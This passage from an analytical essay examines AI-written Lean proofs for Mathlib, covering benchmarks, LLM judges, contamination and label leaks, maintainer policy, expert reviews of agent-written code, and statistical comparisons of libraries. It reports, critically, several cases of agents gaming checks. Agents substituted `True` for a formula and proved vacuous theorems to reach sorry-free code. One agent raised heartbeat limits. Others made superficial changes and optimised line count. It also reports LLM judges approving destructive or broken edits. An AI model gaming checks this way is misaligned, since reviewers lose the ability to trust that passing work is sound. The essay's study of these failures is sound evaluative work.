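The problem is easier for language models when someone has already decided what the code should achieve. *APE-Bench* (Xin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turns commits to Mathlib into exercises for coding agents. The current version has 100 tasks drawn from 67 commits made in January 2026. In one, the agent has to automate the proof that the square root is continuous and add three lemmas about its behaviour at infinity. Lean checks that the result compiles, and three copies of GPT-5.2 then vote on whether it meets the request, is mathematically sound and leaves unrelated code alone. The best of three tested models completed 47% of the tasks.

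The researchers checked the votes against expert ratings of 64 solutions. The majority vote matched the experts on 58 of them, or 90.6%. The researchers don't say how many solutions the experts passed. If the experts passed most of them, a judge that approved everything would also have scored well.

A human reviewer would be unlikely to make some of these mistakes. One task asked for one new fact about Hahn modules, a kind of algebraic structure. The agent added it but also deleted 15 existing lemmas, rewrote eight proofs and renamed six lemmas that other files might use. All three judges accepted the result. They also all accepted a file that stopped in the middle of a declaration and, according to the expert, couldn't compile, although the paper says that all 64 solutions had compiled. Two of the three judges rejected a correct solution because of small, harmless edits that the expert considered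 improvements.

A high score on APE-Bench wouldn't mean that Mathlib's reviewers would merge the code. The task already specifies which lemmas to add and often how to state them, and these are among the decisions that reviewers care about most.

### Has the judge seen the accepted version?

Accepted Mathlib code is in the public library, where anyone collecting training data is likely to find it. The early versions are on pull request pages and old branches. A model may therefore have been trained on the accepted version but not the early one, and might score the accepted version higher for that reason.

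Neither study controls for this. MathlibPR stopped the agents from looking up outcomes during the test, but a model could still remember them from training. It suggests that future tests use pull requests that are still open. Caldwell reports no comparison between pairs from before and after the judges' training. Pull request 11640 dates from before January 2025, since pull requests numbered above 15,000 had been merged by then. The judges had therefore probably had the chance to see its accepted proof. The judge did find a concrete reason in the library for the low score it gave, which is some reassurance about that example.

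A model that recognized the accepted version would score it higher. Recognition could therefore explain part of ProofJudge's success and of the agents' AUROC on MathlibPR, but not the open models' failure. Goedel had Mathlib in its training data and still preferred the earlier version in most of its usable pairs at the first stage.

The simplest remedy is to test on newer code. Xin and colleagues chose commits from 2026 so that the models they tested could not have trained on them. Spangher and colleagues built their trained predictors on a Llama model whose training data ends more than a year before their Mathlib data starts in 2025. On five of their tasks, they also compared older texts with newer ones. The trained model's advantage over stated criteria was no larger for texts old enough to be in Llama's training data. That is encouraging, but the much newer models in ProofJudge may still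 have recognized some of the code, since they may have learned more of Mathlib in training.

### Differences that aren't about the code

The two versions in a pair can also differ because of how researchers recovered them. In MathlibPR, the early version is the total difference between the contributor's branch and the library at the point where the branch split off, while the accepted version comes from the commit that the merge bot added to the library. Both should show the whole contribution, but the researchers don't report testing whether the two methods leave recognisable traces.

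The second stage still contains a clue to which versions were accepted. Records of automatic checks were often missing for accepted versions, so the researchers ran a style linter themselves and marked its output with a header naming the source. Only accepted versions can have that header. A model that wasn't trained on the dataset would not have learned to associate the header with acceptance, but a model trained on it could learn to rely on the header and ignore the mathematics. This is a serious problem for the researchers' proposal to train reward models on the benchmark, unless they remove the header first.

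Spangher and colleagues found several such leaks in their own Mathlib data. The merge bot puts "[Merged by Bors]" at the start of a merged pull request's title, and with that prefix included, the title alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 97.8%. They also withdrew a dataset about revisions after discovering that their method of extracting the earlier code revealed the label. MathlibPR shows models the title at the third stage, and its paper doesn't mention removing the bot's prefix. If the prefix remained, its effect would be limited, because it couldn't distinguish an early version of a merged pull request from the accepted version, which has the same title.

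MathlibPR keeps only the beginning of a long set of changes, so truncation can also hide real differences from a model when a revision comes near the end. Unlike the open models, the agents could have found the missing code in their copy of the library.

ProofJudge uses single declarations, which avoids most truncation, but Caldwell doesn't describe a check for traces of reconstruction either. One could reformat both versions in the same way and see whether the scores change. *CertJudge* proposes a related test for judges of Lean theorems and specifications, in which one makes controlled changes to the code and checks whether the judge responds correctly. This reduces the need for new human ratings whenever the model or its instructions change.

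### How well would an expert do?

No one has published results for Mathlib reviewers on either test. MathlibPR leaves a human comparison to future work, and ProofJudge does not include one. It is therefore unclear how close 80.8% is to the best possible score. A reviewer who saw only the code might disagree with the recorded outcome in many pairs, particularly where the revision was a compromise or the first version was already fine.

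Spangher and colleagues estimated a limit on how well decisions about academic papers can be predicted. Several reviewers assess each submission to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and the assessments of half of them predict the final decision with an AUROC of 88.1%. A similar estimate for Mathlib would need several reviewers to judge the same snapshots independently, without seeing the discussion or knowing which version maintainers had merged.

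## Machine-written contributions under expert review

Mathlib's maintainers allow AI-written code, but their contribution guide says that, as of March 2026, such code fails to meet the library's standard of generality, integration, maintainability and style "by a large margin". A copy of the guide from 4 June 2026 still had this sentence. The maintainers add that nobody can bring code up to this standard without understanding Lean and writing it by hand. They argue that a pull request from someone who doesn't want to learn this takes them more effort than it is worth.

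Contributors who use AI must name the tool in the pull request's description and explain how they used it. They must also understand all of the code and be able to vouch for it. The maintainers mention ethical, ecological, legal and social concerns, but opinions in the community differ strongly, and the maintainers don't enforce a ban.

In the Zulip thread *policy proposal*, Rothgang (2025) suggested the disclosure rule because people and AI systems make different mistakes, so reviewers need to know which kind to look for. Violeta Hernández thought the biggest problem was that AI makes choices its user may not notice. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa considered disclosure irrelevant because reviewers should judge only quality and don't ask whether a friend helped. The maintainer Bryan Gin-ge Chen replied that contributors should credit a friend's help too, and that knowing about AI use changes which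 feedback is worth giving.

### Quality, time and teaching

In *sloplib*, a thread about a separate library for machine-written mathematics, Buzzard (2026) had the impression that most maintainers were "kind of horrified" by the idea of letting AI write Mathlib, and asked what exactly the problem was. Some objections concern code quality, but better code wouldn't necessarily answer the objections about reviewers' time and the teaching that review provides.

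Quality and time both came up when Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, offered Mathlib's contributors a list of results from about 28,800 lines of Lean. A group of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written the code. David Loeffler looked through the list and found that many items, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, duplicated what the library already had. Others were statements without proofs. In Lean, one can give any statement a name, as in this invented example:

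```lean
def EveryNumberIsEven : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, Even n
```

Lean accepts the definition even though the statement is false, because the code only states it and doesn't present it as proved. The agents had handled the Jacobi transformation law, an identity about theta functions, the same way. For another identity, they had written only `True` in place of the formula.

Paris replied that the repository contained 981 proved theorems and about 240 deliberately unproved statements. But many of the proofs were reductions, showing that one unproved statement implies another. Johan Commelin, a maintainer speaking personally, answered that Mathlib has no use for a proof that $P$ implies $Q$ when mathematicians already know how to prove $P$ and the contributor has not formalised that proof.

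Commelin's main objection was that code like this is so easy to generate that it isn't clear why anyone should spend time reviewing it. Commelin also argued that AI systems produce code that looks useful and polished whether or not it is, so people should first test it heavily in projects outside Mathlib. If Commelin is right, reviewers can no longer take tidy code as a sign that its author took care over the mathematics.

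AI could also save reviewers time. In *botbaki* (Morrison 2026), Joseph Myers suggests having AI do the more mechanical parts of review that are still too complicated for a linter, and Kim Morrison replies with a tool for this. Such a tool would reduce the work per pull request, though the number of pull requests could still rise because code is easier to produce.

Many reviewers decline machine-written work partly because review time is constantly short, as the June 2026 copy of Mathlib's statement of values mentions, and partly because their comments may not teach the contributor anything. The second objection applies whatever the quality of the code. A student who learns from a reviewer why their lemma should hold for any ring may apply the lesson for years, but someone who pastes the comment into a chatbot, and the chatbot's answer into the pull request, may learn nothing. In the thread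 on disclosure, Snir Broshi described the annoyance of suspecting that he was really talking to a language model instead of the author.

This objection is weaker when an experienced contributor uses AI for work they fully understand. Telling contributors that many reviewers won't look at machine-written work also gives them a reason to break the disclosure rule. Niels Voss warned in the same thread that if AI use alone counts against a pull request, people will hide it.

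### A proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem

Ilin and Nugent (2026) examined the quality objection in detail in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. They had agents prove a theorem, had an expert review the code, gave the agents the review, and had the same expert review the revised version.

The theorem was Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in algebraic geometry. A sheaf of abelian groups on a space assigns a group to each open set, and elements that agree on overlaps fit together uniquely. For example, a sheaf can assign to each open set the group of continuous functions on it. The sheaf's cohomology groups $H^1, H^2, \dots$ measure obstructions to building global objects from local ones. In a Noetherian space, every shrinking sequence of closed sets eventually stops shrinking. By the theorem, $H^n$ is zero on such a space whenever $n$ is greater than the space's dimension.

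Ilin and Nugent wrote the formal statement by hand. With other letters, and the arguments in a different order, it reads:

```lean
theorem vanishing (Y : TopCat) [NoetherianSpace Y] (G : Sheaf AddCommGrpCat Y)
    (i : ℕ) (hi : topologicalKrullDim Y < i) : Subsingleton (Sheaf.H G i)
```

`Subsingleton` means the group has at most one element, which makes it the zero group. All the definitions in the statement come from Mathlib, so the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by defining cohomology to be zero, the danger Commelin and Topaz had described for Ext.

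The agent, Claude Code, received the statement and a textbook proof by Hartshorne. The proof works by induction on the dimension and uses constructions that Mathlib didn't have, so the agent had to design its own definitions. It finished in nine days, on 4 April 2026, with help on some lemmas from another prover, Aristotle. The result was about 5,000 lines without `sorry`, and its overall structure was what the expert expected.

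Ilin and Nugent write that the agent had no human guidance beyond the statement and the textbook proof. Their records suggest it had more, since most of the saved versions in this phase came from interactive sessions. An author also intervened when proofs became too slow, telling the agent to make everything compile under Lean's default limit of 200,000 "heartbeats", a measure of the computation spent on each proof. The agent had kept raising the limit, to as much as 12.8 million. Removing the higher limits increased the number of gaps from 3 to 24, and the agent closed them largely by splitting long proofs into named lemmas. Mathlib's reviewers would also have asked for the default limit, because they usually take a raised limit as a sign that something is wrong with the code.

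### One good definition in 62

The expert spent a week on the first review. The agent wrote 62 definitions over the whole project and did only one correctly, `TopCat.closedIncl`, which is the inclusion of a closed set into the surrounding space. Mathlib already had the corresponding construction for open sets, with an API, and the agent had probably copied it.

One of the bad definitions amounted to this, though the name here is invented:

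```lean
def BelowDim (X : TopCat) (n : ℕ) : Prop := n < topologicalKrullDim X
```

Anyone can write the inequality directly, so the definition only adds a name to learn. It also hinders automation, because the tactic `simp` chooses lemmas by the form of the goal and won't apply a lemma about `<` to `BelowDim X n` unless someone unfolds the definition first.

Another definition was named `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`. It is equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections`, which gives the elements of a sheaf over an open set. The name refers to cohomology, filtered colimits and $H^1$, which are unrelated to the definition. The agent was presumably working on a proof about them at the time.

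The duplication does more harm than the name. Suppose someone proves that the agent's version respects addition and registers this fact for Lean to find automatically. A later user can prove the two versions are equal and replace one with the other. But Lean may not treat the facts registered for the two versions as the same, in which case the proof fails with an error that is very hard to understand.

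Some definitions were correct but too narrow. The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for abelian groups on topological spaces, although the idea also makes sense for sheaves of rings and in more general settings. Anyone who later builds the general version will have to prove that it agrees with the agent's definition and transfer the agent's theorems to it, as contributors once did for fraction fields.

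Other mistakes were smaller. The agent gave `Order.height` a new name using `def` instead of `abbrev`, so users must unfold the name before they can apply Mathlib's theorems about height. It also defined `familyMap f` as another name for `Sigma.desc f`, which is only one character longer. In three places, the agent should have stated a theorem that a certain map is bijective but instead defined a new object that packages the map with its inverse, so users have to work with that object rather than the map.

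The count of 61 bad definitions doesn't show how machines compare with people, because nobody reviewed a human first draft in the same way. As Best observed, human contributors also tend to prove background results only in the form their project needs. The expert co-wrote the paper and knew that an agent had written the code. Still, Ilin and Nugent have published both reviews and the project's logs, so other experts can check the verdicts. Some verdicts, such as the one that a definition duplicated `sheafSections`, hardly depend on taste.

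### What the agents fixed

The authors turned the first review into a checklist, and Claude and Codex worked on it for about two weeks. The second review found that they had dealt with some complaints completely and others hardly at all:

| Complaint or request | Revised version |
|---|---|
| Confusing file names | Fixed |
| Theorems with a specific unnecessary hypothesis | Fixed |
| Theorems proving only "if $x = 0$ then $y = 0$" where $x = y$ holds | Fixed, even where this required a large revision |
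| No API for dimension | Much better, though still below Mathlib's standard |
| No API for cohomology | New file of almost 800 lines, mostly lemmas for single uses |
| Long, hard-to-read proofs | Better in some files, still bad in the most technical ones |
| Other theorems that could be more general | Few useful changes |
| Poor definitions | No noticeable improvement |

The unnecessary hypothesis required a short exact sequence, a standard way of relating three sheaves, to come from a particular construction, but the theorems held for any short exact sequence. The agents easily removed the hypothesis once the reviewer pointed this out. When the reviewer asked them to look for similar cases themselves, they made a few artificial changes and missed the other cases.

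Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to "crisp completion predicates", or clear tests of whether a task is finished. An agent can search for an old name and confirm that it is gone, or check that a theorem compiles without a hypothesis. No such test exists for a good definition, because its value depends on work that people haven't done yet.

The cohomology request combined both kinds of task. The reviewer asked the agents to stop unfolding the definition of cohomology in later files, which is easy to check. They largely did, and the later proofs became much cleaner. The reviewer also asked for an API, and the agents added a lemma whenever a proof needed one. A human designer would have looked for a few central properties from which the others follow. Both approaches avoid unfolding the definition in later files, so checking for unfolding can't distinguish between them.

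Dimension is a much simpler concept than cohomology, and the agents' API for it came closer to Mathlib's standard. Ilin and Nugent take this as a sign that agents can design well when the request is specific enough. They recommend that experts spend their time on definitions, theorem statements and overall organisation, and leave narrow revisions with a clear test to the agents. Their recommendation is close to Myers's proposal for reviewing pull requests, except that here the machine revises the code instead of commenting on it.

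### Line count as a target

After the main revision, the agents spent two days trying to reduce the number of lines of code while keeping everything compiling, a target that a program can measure exactly. They found real redundancy, but the result was only loosely related to what the expert had asked for.

It isn't hard to see why. Removing a duplicate definition shortens the code and improves it. But an API should include lemmas that nobody needs yet, and by line count these are waste. Generalising the finitely generated subsheaves could also make the code longer, since a general construction needs convenient special cases for everyday use. An agent that only wants fewer lines would therefore avoid some of the changes that a reviewer wants most. (The cost formula from the blogger thequantummilkman, which penalises the total length of the code, would create the same incentive.)

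Relying on a measurable target had also caused trouble from the start in Ilin and Nugent's project. The agent's first target was code without `sorry`, and often the easiest way to produce it was to prove "if $x = 0$ then $y = 0$".

### Three lemmas that reached Mathlib

Machine-written work has done better where it didn't need new definitions. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for folklore lemmas, small facts that mathematicians use without comment but that may be missing from the library. They gave GPT-5.1 each of 109 Mathlib files in turn and asked for at least 100 missing lemmas per file. The model proposed 9,148, filtered out those it judged false and repaired the Lean code of the rest. The researchers then removed the statements that an automatic tactic could prove immediately, which left 4,028. Several models together proved 1,506 of these.

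The researchers chose six of the proved lemmas, cleaned up the names and proofs by hand, and submitted them to Mathlib. Maintainers merged three and rejected one as redundant. The researchers didn't pursue the other two before finishing the paper.

One of the merged lemmas concerns Grönwall's bound, which limits how fast a quantity can grow. If the quantity starts at $a$ or less, and its rate of growth is at most $k$ times its size plus $e$, then for $k > 0$ its size at time $t$ is at most

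$$a\,\exp(kt) + \frac{e}{k}\big(\exp(kt) - 1\big).$$

Mathlib calls this bound `gronwallBound`. The new lemma states that it increases with time, or more precisely never decreases, when the three constants aren't negative. With other letters:

```lean
lemma gronwallBound_mono {a k e : ℝ} (ha : 0 ≤ a) (he : 0 ≤ e) (hk : 0 ≤ k) :
    Monotone (gronwallBound a k e)
```

The proof unfolds the definition, treats $k = 0$ separately because the formula divides by $k$, and uses `gcongr` in each case. Without the lemma, everyone who needed the fact would have to repeat those steps.

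The second lemma is that two random variables that are equal with probability 1 have the same central moments, such as the variance. The third is about probability kernels, which are unrelated to Lean's kernel. A probability kernel assigns a measure to each input, and a constant one always assigns the same measure. The lemma is that restricting a constant kernel to a set gives the same result as restricting the measure first and then forming the constant kernel.

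All three lemmas extend the API of a definition that people had already designed. Similarly, `TopCat.closedIncl`, the one successful definition in the vanishing theorem project, had a close model in the library. Language models may be good at finding what is missing from an existing pattern but much worse at establishing a new one. This is only a guess, since it rests on three lemmas and one definition.

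The researchers picked and improved the six lemmas they submitted, so the three merges don't show how many of the other 1,500 would be accepted. The rejected lemma also points to a weakness in the method, which gave GPT-5.1 only one file when it proposed lemmas and no way to search the rest of the library for duplicates. Loeffler's first complaint about Paris's list was about duplicates too.

GPT-5.1 also sometimes left out necessary hypotheses, whereas the agent in Ilin and Nugent's project included unnecessary ones. Liu and colleagues had experts attempt 138 statements that no model had proved. The experts proved 107, and 25 of the remaining 31 were missing a necessary condition or a relation between their objects. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the agent probably comes from their tasks. Extra conditions help an agent that has to finish a proof, while a model that only proposes statements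 doesn't attempt the proof that could reveal a missing condition.

Liu and colleagues didn't submit the other lemmas because that would have placed a large burden on volunteers. They spent about $700 on the whole process, or 46 cents for each of the 1,506 proved lemmas, not counting their own editing. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each lemma, the reviews would take 251 hours. Commelin's objection about time can therefore apply even when most of the lemmas are good.

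### Larger proofs and newer models

Experts commented on the style of large machine-written proofs before 2026. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) invited comments on a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, and Matthew Ballard replied, "Those are some monster proof bodies."

In *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser Theory in Lean*, Armstrong and Kempe (2026) supervised language models more closely than Ilin and Nugent had. They supplied detailed plans and stepped in whenever the work stalled. De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory concerns equations such as the one for steady heat flow through a material whose conductivity may jump from point to point. One of its main results is that the temperature is still continuous. According to the *DeGiorgi* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, the code runs to about 56,000 lines and took roughly two weeks to write.

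About 20,000 of those lines develop Sobolev spaces, whose functions have derivatives in a weak sense. Armstrong and Kempe describe this material as reusable, but that is their own assessment, and Mathlib reviewers would probably want to discuss some of their decisions. For example, Mathlib's $L^p$ spaces treat functions that are equal almost everywhere as the same element. Converting between these elements and ordinary functions sometimes exceeded Lean's resource limits, so the project has its own tools for ordinary functions. This was a sensible way to finish the proof, but people who want to combine the results with Mathlib's $L^p$ theory may have to translate between the two, and a reviewer might prefer to make the conversion faster.

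A reviewer would probably also ask about dimension 2, since the theorems require at least 3. Armstrong and Kempe note that the two-dimensional case follows by adding a dummy variable, but someone has to write out that argument in a formal library. They do give explicit formulas for all the constants in their estimates, which fits the maintainers' preference for strong conclusions. Because they planned the work themselves, the code is weaker evidence of what a model would design on its own.

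Models have improved since the spring. Kevin Buzzard, also a Mathlib maintainer, describes one example in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July 2026 post on the Xena Project blog. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used the company's model Sol to formalise a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. In three weeks, Sol wrote 1.2 million lines, including proofs of hard theorems in number theory that Buzzard had considered out of reach a year earlier. Buzzard calls the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent". This is an overall impression rather than an audit like that of the vanishing theorem, but it suggests that quality was still uneven.

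Proofs have since grown larger. Anthropic describes one from August 2026 with 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, which two independent programs checked. Size and correctness don't show whether a proof's definitions are good, and neither do rankings on Lean's formalization leaderboard, which verifies solutions automatically. Finding out whether newer models choose better definitions than the agents of spring 2026 would require another expert review, preferably by someone outside the project.

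One of the results in Buzzard's post is small enough for an ordinary review. Sol found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's about group schemes, and another model, Fable, formalised it in 1,076 lines. Buzzard confirmed in less than five minutes that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts and correctly expressed the intended claim, and that the proof compiled. The colleague who had sent the file submitted it to Mathlib at Buzzard's suggestion. A reviewer there would also have to read the proof, look for lemmas worth stating separately, and decide which file the counterexample belongs in.

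## Measured differences between human-reviewed and machine-written libraries

The expert who reviewed the agents' proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem spent a week on about 5,000 lines of code. At that speed, reviewing Tau Ceti, a machine-written library of 6.5 million lines, would take 25 years. It is much faster to have a program measure features of the code, such as proof length, and compare them with Mathlib's.

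*Lean Census* compares six libraries. Two of them, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics), are human-written, which here means that people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it. The other four are machine-written: Tau Ceti, Meta's Atlas, FormalFrontier (a collection of 44 libraries based on textbooks and research papers) and CSLib Frontier, which builds on CSLib. The researchers left out projects aimed at a single theorem and some very large machine-written projects that take a lot of computation to build and analyse.

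Any library will differ from Mathlib in some way, so the researchers needed to know how large a difference is unusual. They treated each of Mathlib's 26 top-level areas, such as topology, as a separate library. If a machine-written library falls within the range of these areas on some measure, it is no more unusual on that measure than part of Mathlib is.

### What the counts mean for someone reusing the code

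This small theorem, adapted from one of Aryal's examples, illustrates several of the counts:

```lean
theorem le_add_one_of_chain (x y z : ℕ) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) :
    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The line beginning with `have` is an inline claim, so no other proof can cite it. The proof has 14 tokens if each name counts as one. That length is typical of human-written libraries, whose median proofs have 10 to 17 tokens, compared with 22 to 49 in the machine-written libraries.

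The theorem has five explicit arguments (the ones in round brackets), and anyone who uses it has to write all five, even if only as blanks. Lean could work out `x`, `y` and `z` from the two inequalities, so a Mathlib contributor would put them in curly brackets. This makes them implicit and leaves the user two arguments to supply.

Two more counts concern whole declarations. An instance registers a fact, such as that the real line is a Hausdorff space, so that Lean can find it automatically and users don't have to supply it themselves. Other files cannot use a private declaration, so anyone who needs it elsewhere has to copy it or change the original.

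The last count is the share of a library's text in declarations that exactly one other declaration in the library uses.

| Library | Inline claims per theorem | Instances | Private | Theorems with 3+ explicit arguments | Text used once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.21 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 23% | 31% |
| Range of Mathlib's areas | 0.03–0.52 | 2.2–27.4% | 0.0–6.9% | 7–37% | not given |
| CSLib | 0.31 | 6.2% | 4.1% | 24% | 36% |
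| PhysLib | 0.64 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% | 43% |
| FormalFrontier | 0.81 | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% | 37% |
| Tau Ceti | 0.89 | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% | 42% |
| CSLib Frontier | 1.61 | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% | 51% |
| Atlas | 3.22 | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% | 61% |

Private declarations and explicit arguments separate the two groups most clearly. On both measures, every machine-written library is above the range of Mathlib's areas, and the two human-written libraries are within it. Inline claims also separate the groups, but PhysLib, which people review, is above the range too. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti are toward the low end of the range for instances.

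The share of text in declarations used once does not separate human-reviewed from machine-written libraries. FormalFrontier is level with CSLib, and Tau Ceti is slightly below PhysLib. Only CSLib Frontier and Atlas stand out, with at least half of their text in such declarations. Most of these declarations lead to further declarations, forming chains of lemmas that divide a proof into steps but are not shared with other proofs.

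The difference in inline claims appears across many proofs, not just a few enormous ones. Nearly one in five theorems in Atlas has five or more inline claims, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib. Proof length alone doesn't explain the difference. For every hundred tactic steps, the machine-written libraries introduce 12 to 21 new facts and the human-written ones 6 to 8.

*Lean Census* generally doesn't control for subject, but CSLib and CSLib Frontier cover the same subject. The median proof has 12 tokens in CSLib and 34 in CSLib Frontier, which also has five times as many inline claims per theorem. The two libraries still differ in size and aim.

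The researchers computed several dozen statistics and chose the ones that best illustrated the differences. Their full list includes some that favour the machine-written libraries. For example, the median definition has two theorems about it in Mathlib and five in Tau Ceti, and 57% of Mathlib's definitions have fewer than three theorems, compared with 30% of Tau Ceti's. But more lemmas do not necessarily make a better API. Ilin and Nugent's project had many lemmas about cohomology, and they did not form a good API.

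These counts are partly motivated by the idea that good mathematics states each fact once and refers to it many times. *Lean Census* takes this idea from *Compression is all you need* (2026), in which Aksenov and colleagues argue that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems make human mathematics unusually compressible. One way to measure this is to replace every reference in a declaration with what it refers to, down to the most basic symbols, and see how much longer the declaration becomes. The researchers tried a variant of this measure, but the results differed as much among Mathlib's areas as among the libraries.

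The median theorem in Mathlib rests on a chain of 15 references within its own area, compared with 3 to 9 in the other six libraries. The other human-written libraries also have short chains, and chains grow as a library gets larger and older, so the difference isn't evidence of better or worse design. *The network structure of Mathlib* (2026) studies the library's whole network of dependencies.

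### Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs

Mathlib's community also writes and reviews proofs that nobody is expected to build on, and keeps them outside the main library in two collections called Archive and Counterexamples. These collections are a useful comparison because the same community applies its standards to code with a different purpose.

These collections resemble the machine-written libraries in proof structure. They have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti and four times as many as Mathlib, and 31% of their theorems have at least one. But they resemble the human-written libraries in their shares of instances (6.4% of declarations), private declarations (3.3%), and theorems with three or more explicit arguments (19%).

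Some of the difference in inline claims may therefore come from the purpose of the code, since a contributor proving one result has little reason to state every step separately. The community readily accepts inline claims in collections where it doesn't expect anyone to reuse the steps, so its preference for small lemmas in Mathlib probably has more to do with reuse than with how a proof should look.

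Purpose explains the private declarations less convincingly. One would expect more of them in one-off proofs, where nobody needs the intermediate results, but the community rarely uses them there either. Habit or a convention that reviewers enforce everywhere could explain this.

*Lean Census* also has evidence against explaining the inline claims by a library's purpose. Theorems that other declarations use have more inline claims than theorems that nothing else uses, both in Mathlib (0.28 against 0.09) and in Atlas (3.47 against 2.17). If purpose were the explanation, the inline claims might be concentrated in the unused theorems, which are common in a library built to reach certain target theorems. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a lemma that supports one target also counts as used, and its author may have written it with only that target in mind. Comparing whole collections avoids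 this problem.

### Tau Ceti's statements and proofs

AI systems write the Tau Ceti library, and people control its roadmap. Its contributors aim for reuse and generality, but say they don't aim to curate mathematics as Mathlib's contributors do. By one measure, Tau Ceti differs less from Mathlib in its statements than in its proofs.

For each statistic, the researchers converted a library's values into percentiles of Mathlib's and calculated how far apart the two distributions were. They divided that distance by the median distance between one area of Mathlib and the rest to get a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a library is as far from Mathlib as a typical area of Mathlib is from the rest. Tau Ceti's ratio is 0.79 for statements and 2.94 for proofs. CSLib and PhysLib are further from Mathlib than Tau Ceti on statements, at 1.65 and 1.69, but closer on proofs, at 1.91 and 1.53.

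The 0.79 is a median over several statistics, some of which differ widely between the libraries, so it doesn't mean that reviewers would accept Tau Ceti's statements. The median statement is 44 to 49 tokens long in the machine-written libraries and 31 to 35 in the human-written ones, and Tau Ceti has almost twice Mathlib's share of theorems with many explicit arguments. Subject may also affect the comparison, since Tau Ceti and Mathlib both cover basic mathematics, while CSLib and PhysLib don't.

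Reviewers care more about statements than about proofs, because later work depends on the statements. If the two kinds of library really do have similar statements, then their worst differences are in the proofs, which are the easiest part of the code to replace.

### OpenAI's proofs and human research code

Aryal compared Mathlib with a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics, containing about 36,000 theorems. The study also included human-written research projects, each a formalisation of one difficult result. Like Mathlib's archive, these projects help separate the effect of the author from the effect of the purpose.

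Aryal compared the code by its text alone, training a simple language model on Mathlib to predict each token from the four before it. Prediction error was measured in bits per token, with higher figures meaning worse prediction. The error was 5.15 on parts of Mathlib that the model hadn't seen and 7.00 on OpenAI's code. But about three quarters of that gap came from names, and the error on the human research code was 6.67, much closer to the figure for OpenAI's code than to Mathlib's.

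Two directories in the human projects were exceptions. People had written them to be added to Mathlib, and they scored 5.15 bits, the same as Mathlib. This is very little data, but it suggests that the same community writes differently depending on where the code is going. The model measures how well code conforms to Mathlib's conventions, which isn't the same as how good it is. *Lean Census* reached a similar conclusion about its own text measures, on which CSLib and PhysLib were as far from Mathlib as any machine-written library.

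Names matter less in the formal proofs that Lean produces from the tactics. Aryal reduced each step to its general form, such as combining two equations into a third, and compared how often each form occurred. OpenAI's mix of forms was 280 bits from Mathlib's, while random samples of Mathlib were typically 49 bits from the rest of the library.

Such a distance can depend on convention. Mathlib's contributors recently switched from the arithmetic tactic `omega` to `lia`, which does the same job, while OpenAI's proofs still use `omega`. Aryal counted the two as one tactic because counting them separately would raise the distance from 280 to 316 bits, even though the choice between them doesn't make a proof better or worse.

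House style is only one of five reasons Aryal gives for not treating distance from Mathlib as a measure of quality:

- Mathlib's reviewers have made its proofs follow their conventions.
- Its contributors write general lemmas for other people, while research projects aim at particular results.
- Researchers have to compile everything against one version of Mathlib, and some older proofs no longer work. Longer proofs break more often, so the remaining sample is biased towards short ones.
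- Tactics add their own steps to the formal proof, so a proof reflects its author's tools as well as its author.
- Mathlib covers some subjects much more heavily than OpenAI's library does.

Automatic tactics account for about a third of the distance between OpenAI's mix and Mathlib's. After Aryal collapsed the output of each automatic tactic into a single step, OpenAI's mix was still 3.7 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples were. The same ratio for human research code fell from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within the range of chance. Differences in subject matter could explain part of OpenAI's remaining distance.

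### Comparing a proof with itself

A measure that doesn't refer to Mathlib avoids most of these problems. Aryal asks whether a proof's inline claims make it shorter than it would be without them. Suppose that the proof of a claim has size $s$ and that the larger proof uses the claim $u$ times. Without the claim, the author would need $u$ copies of its proof instead of one, which adds $(u-1)s$. Stating and citing the claim costs about $u+1$, so the claim saves space when

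$$(u-1)s > u+1.$$

A claim of size 10 that the proof uses three times saves 20 in size and adds 4. A claim used once saves nothing, however long its proof is. The small theorem above uses the claim `hxz` only once, and removing it leaves the shorter proof `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)`.

By this measure, 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their inline claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's and 26% of those in human research code. The research code has 0.64 claims per hundred steps, compared with Mathlib's 0.36 and OpenAI's 1.20. If purpose affects OpenAI's projects as much as human ones, it explains about a third of the difference between Mathlib's claim rate and OpenAI's. That estimate is rough because the human research code Aryal compiled comes from only two research efforts.

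OpenAI's proofs also repeat passages that could be named once and reused. Aryal removed every inline claim, looked for repeated passages, and calculated how much space naming them would save. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the available saving, the human research code 61%, and OpenAI's proofs 31%. Among proofs that don't call automatic tactics, the figures are 86%, 82% and 55%. This is better evidence of a difference between human and machine authors than distance from Mathlib, because the measure doesn't depend on Mathlib's style and the human research code scores close to Mathlib.

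This method finds only exact repetition, but a good lemma is usually a general statement that applies to several different cases. The method would not count the antilipschitz maps that Kudryashov noticed in two different theorems. The possible reductions are also small, since sharing could halve the size of only about 2% of Mathlib's proofs.

A shorter proof may be harder to read. Even in Mathlib, 74% of inline claims are used only once, so they usually organise a proof rather than shorten it. Some readers will prefer the small theorem with `hxz` in it. Aryal presents the results as facts about the proofs, not judgements of their mathematical worth.

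### Proofs of Euclid's propositions

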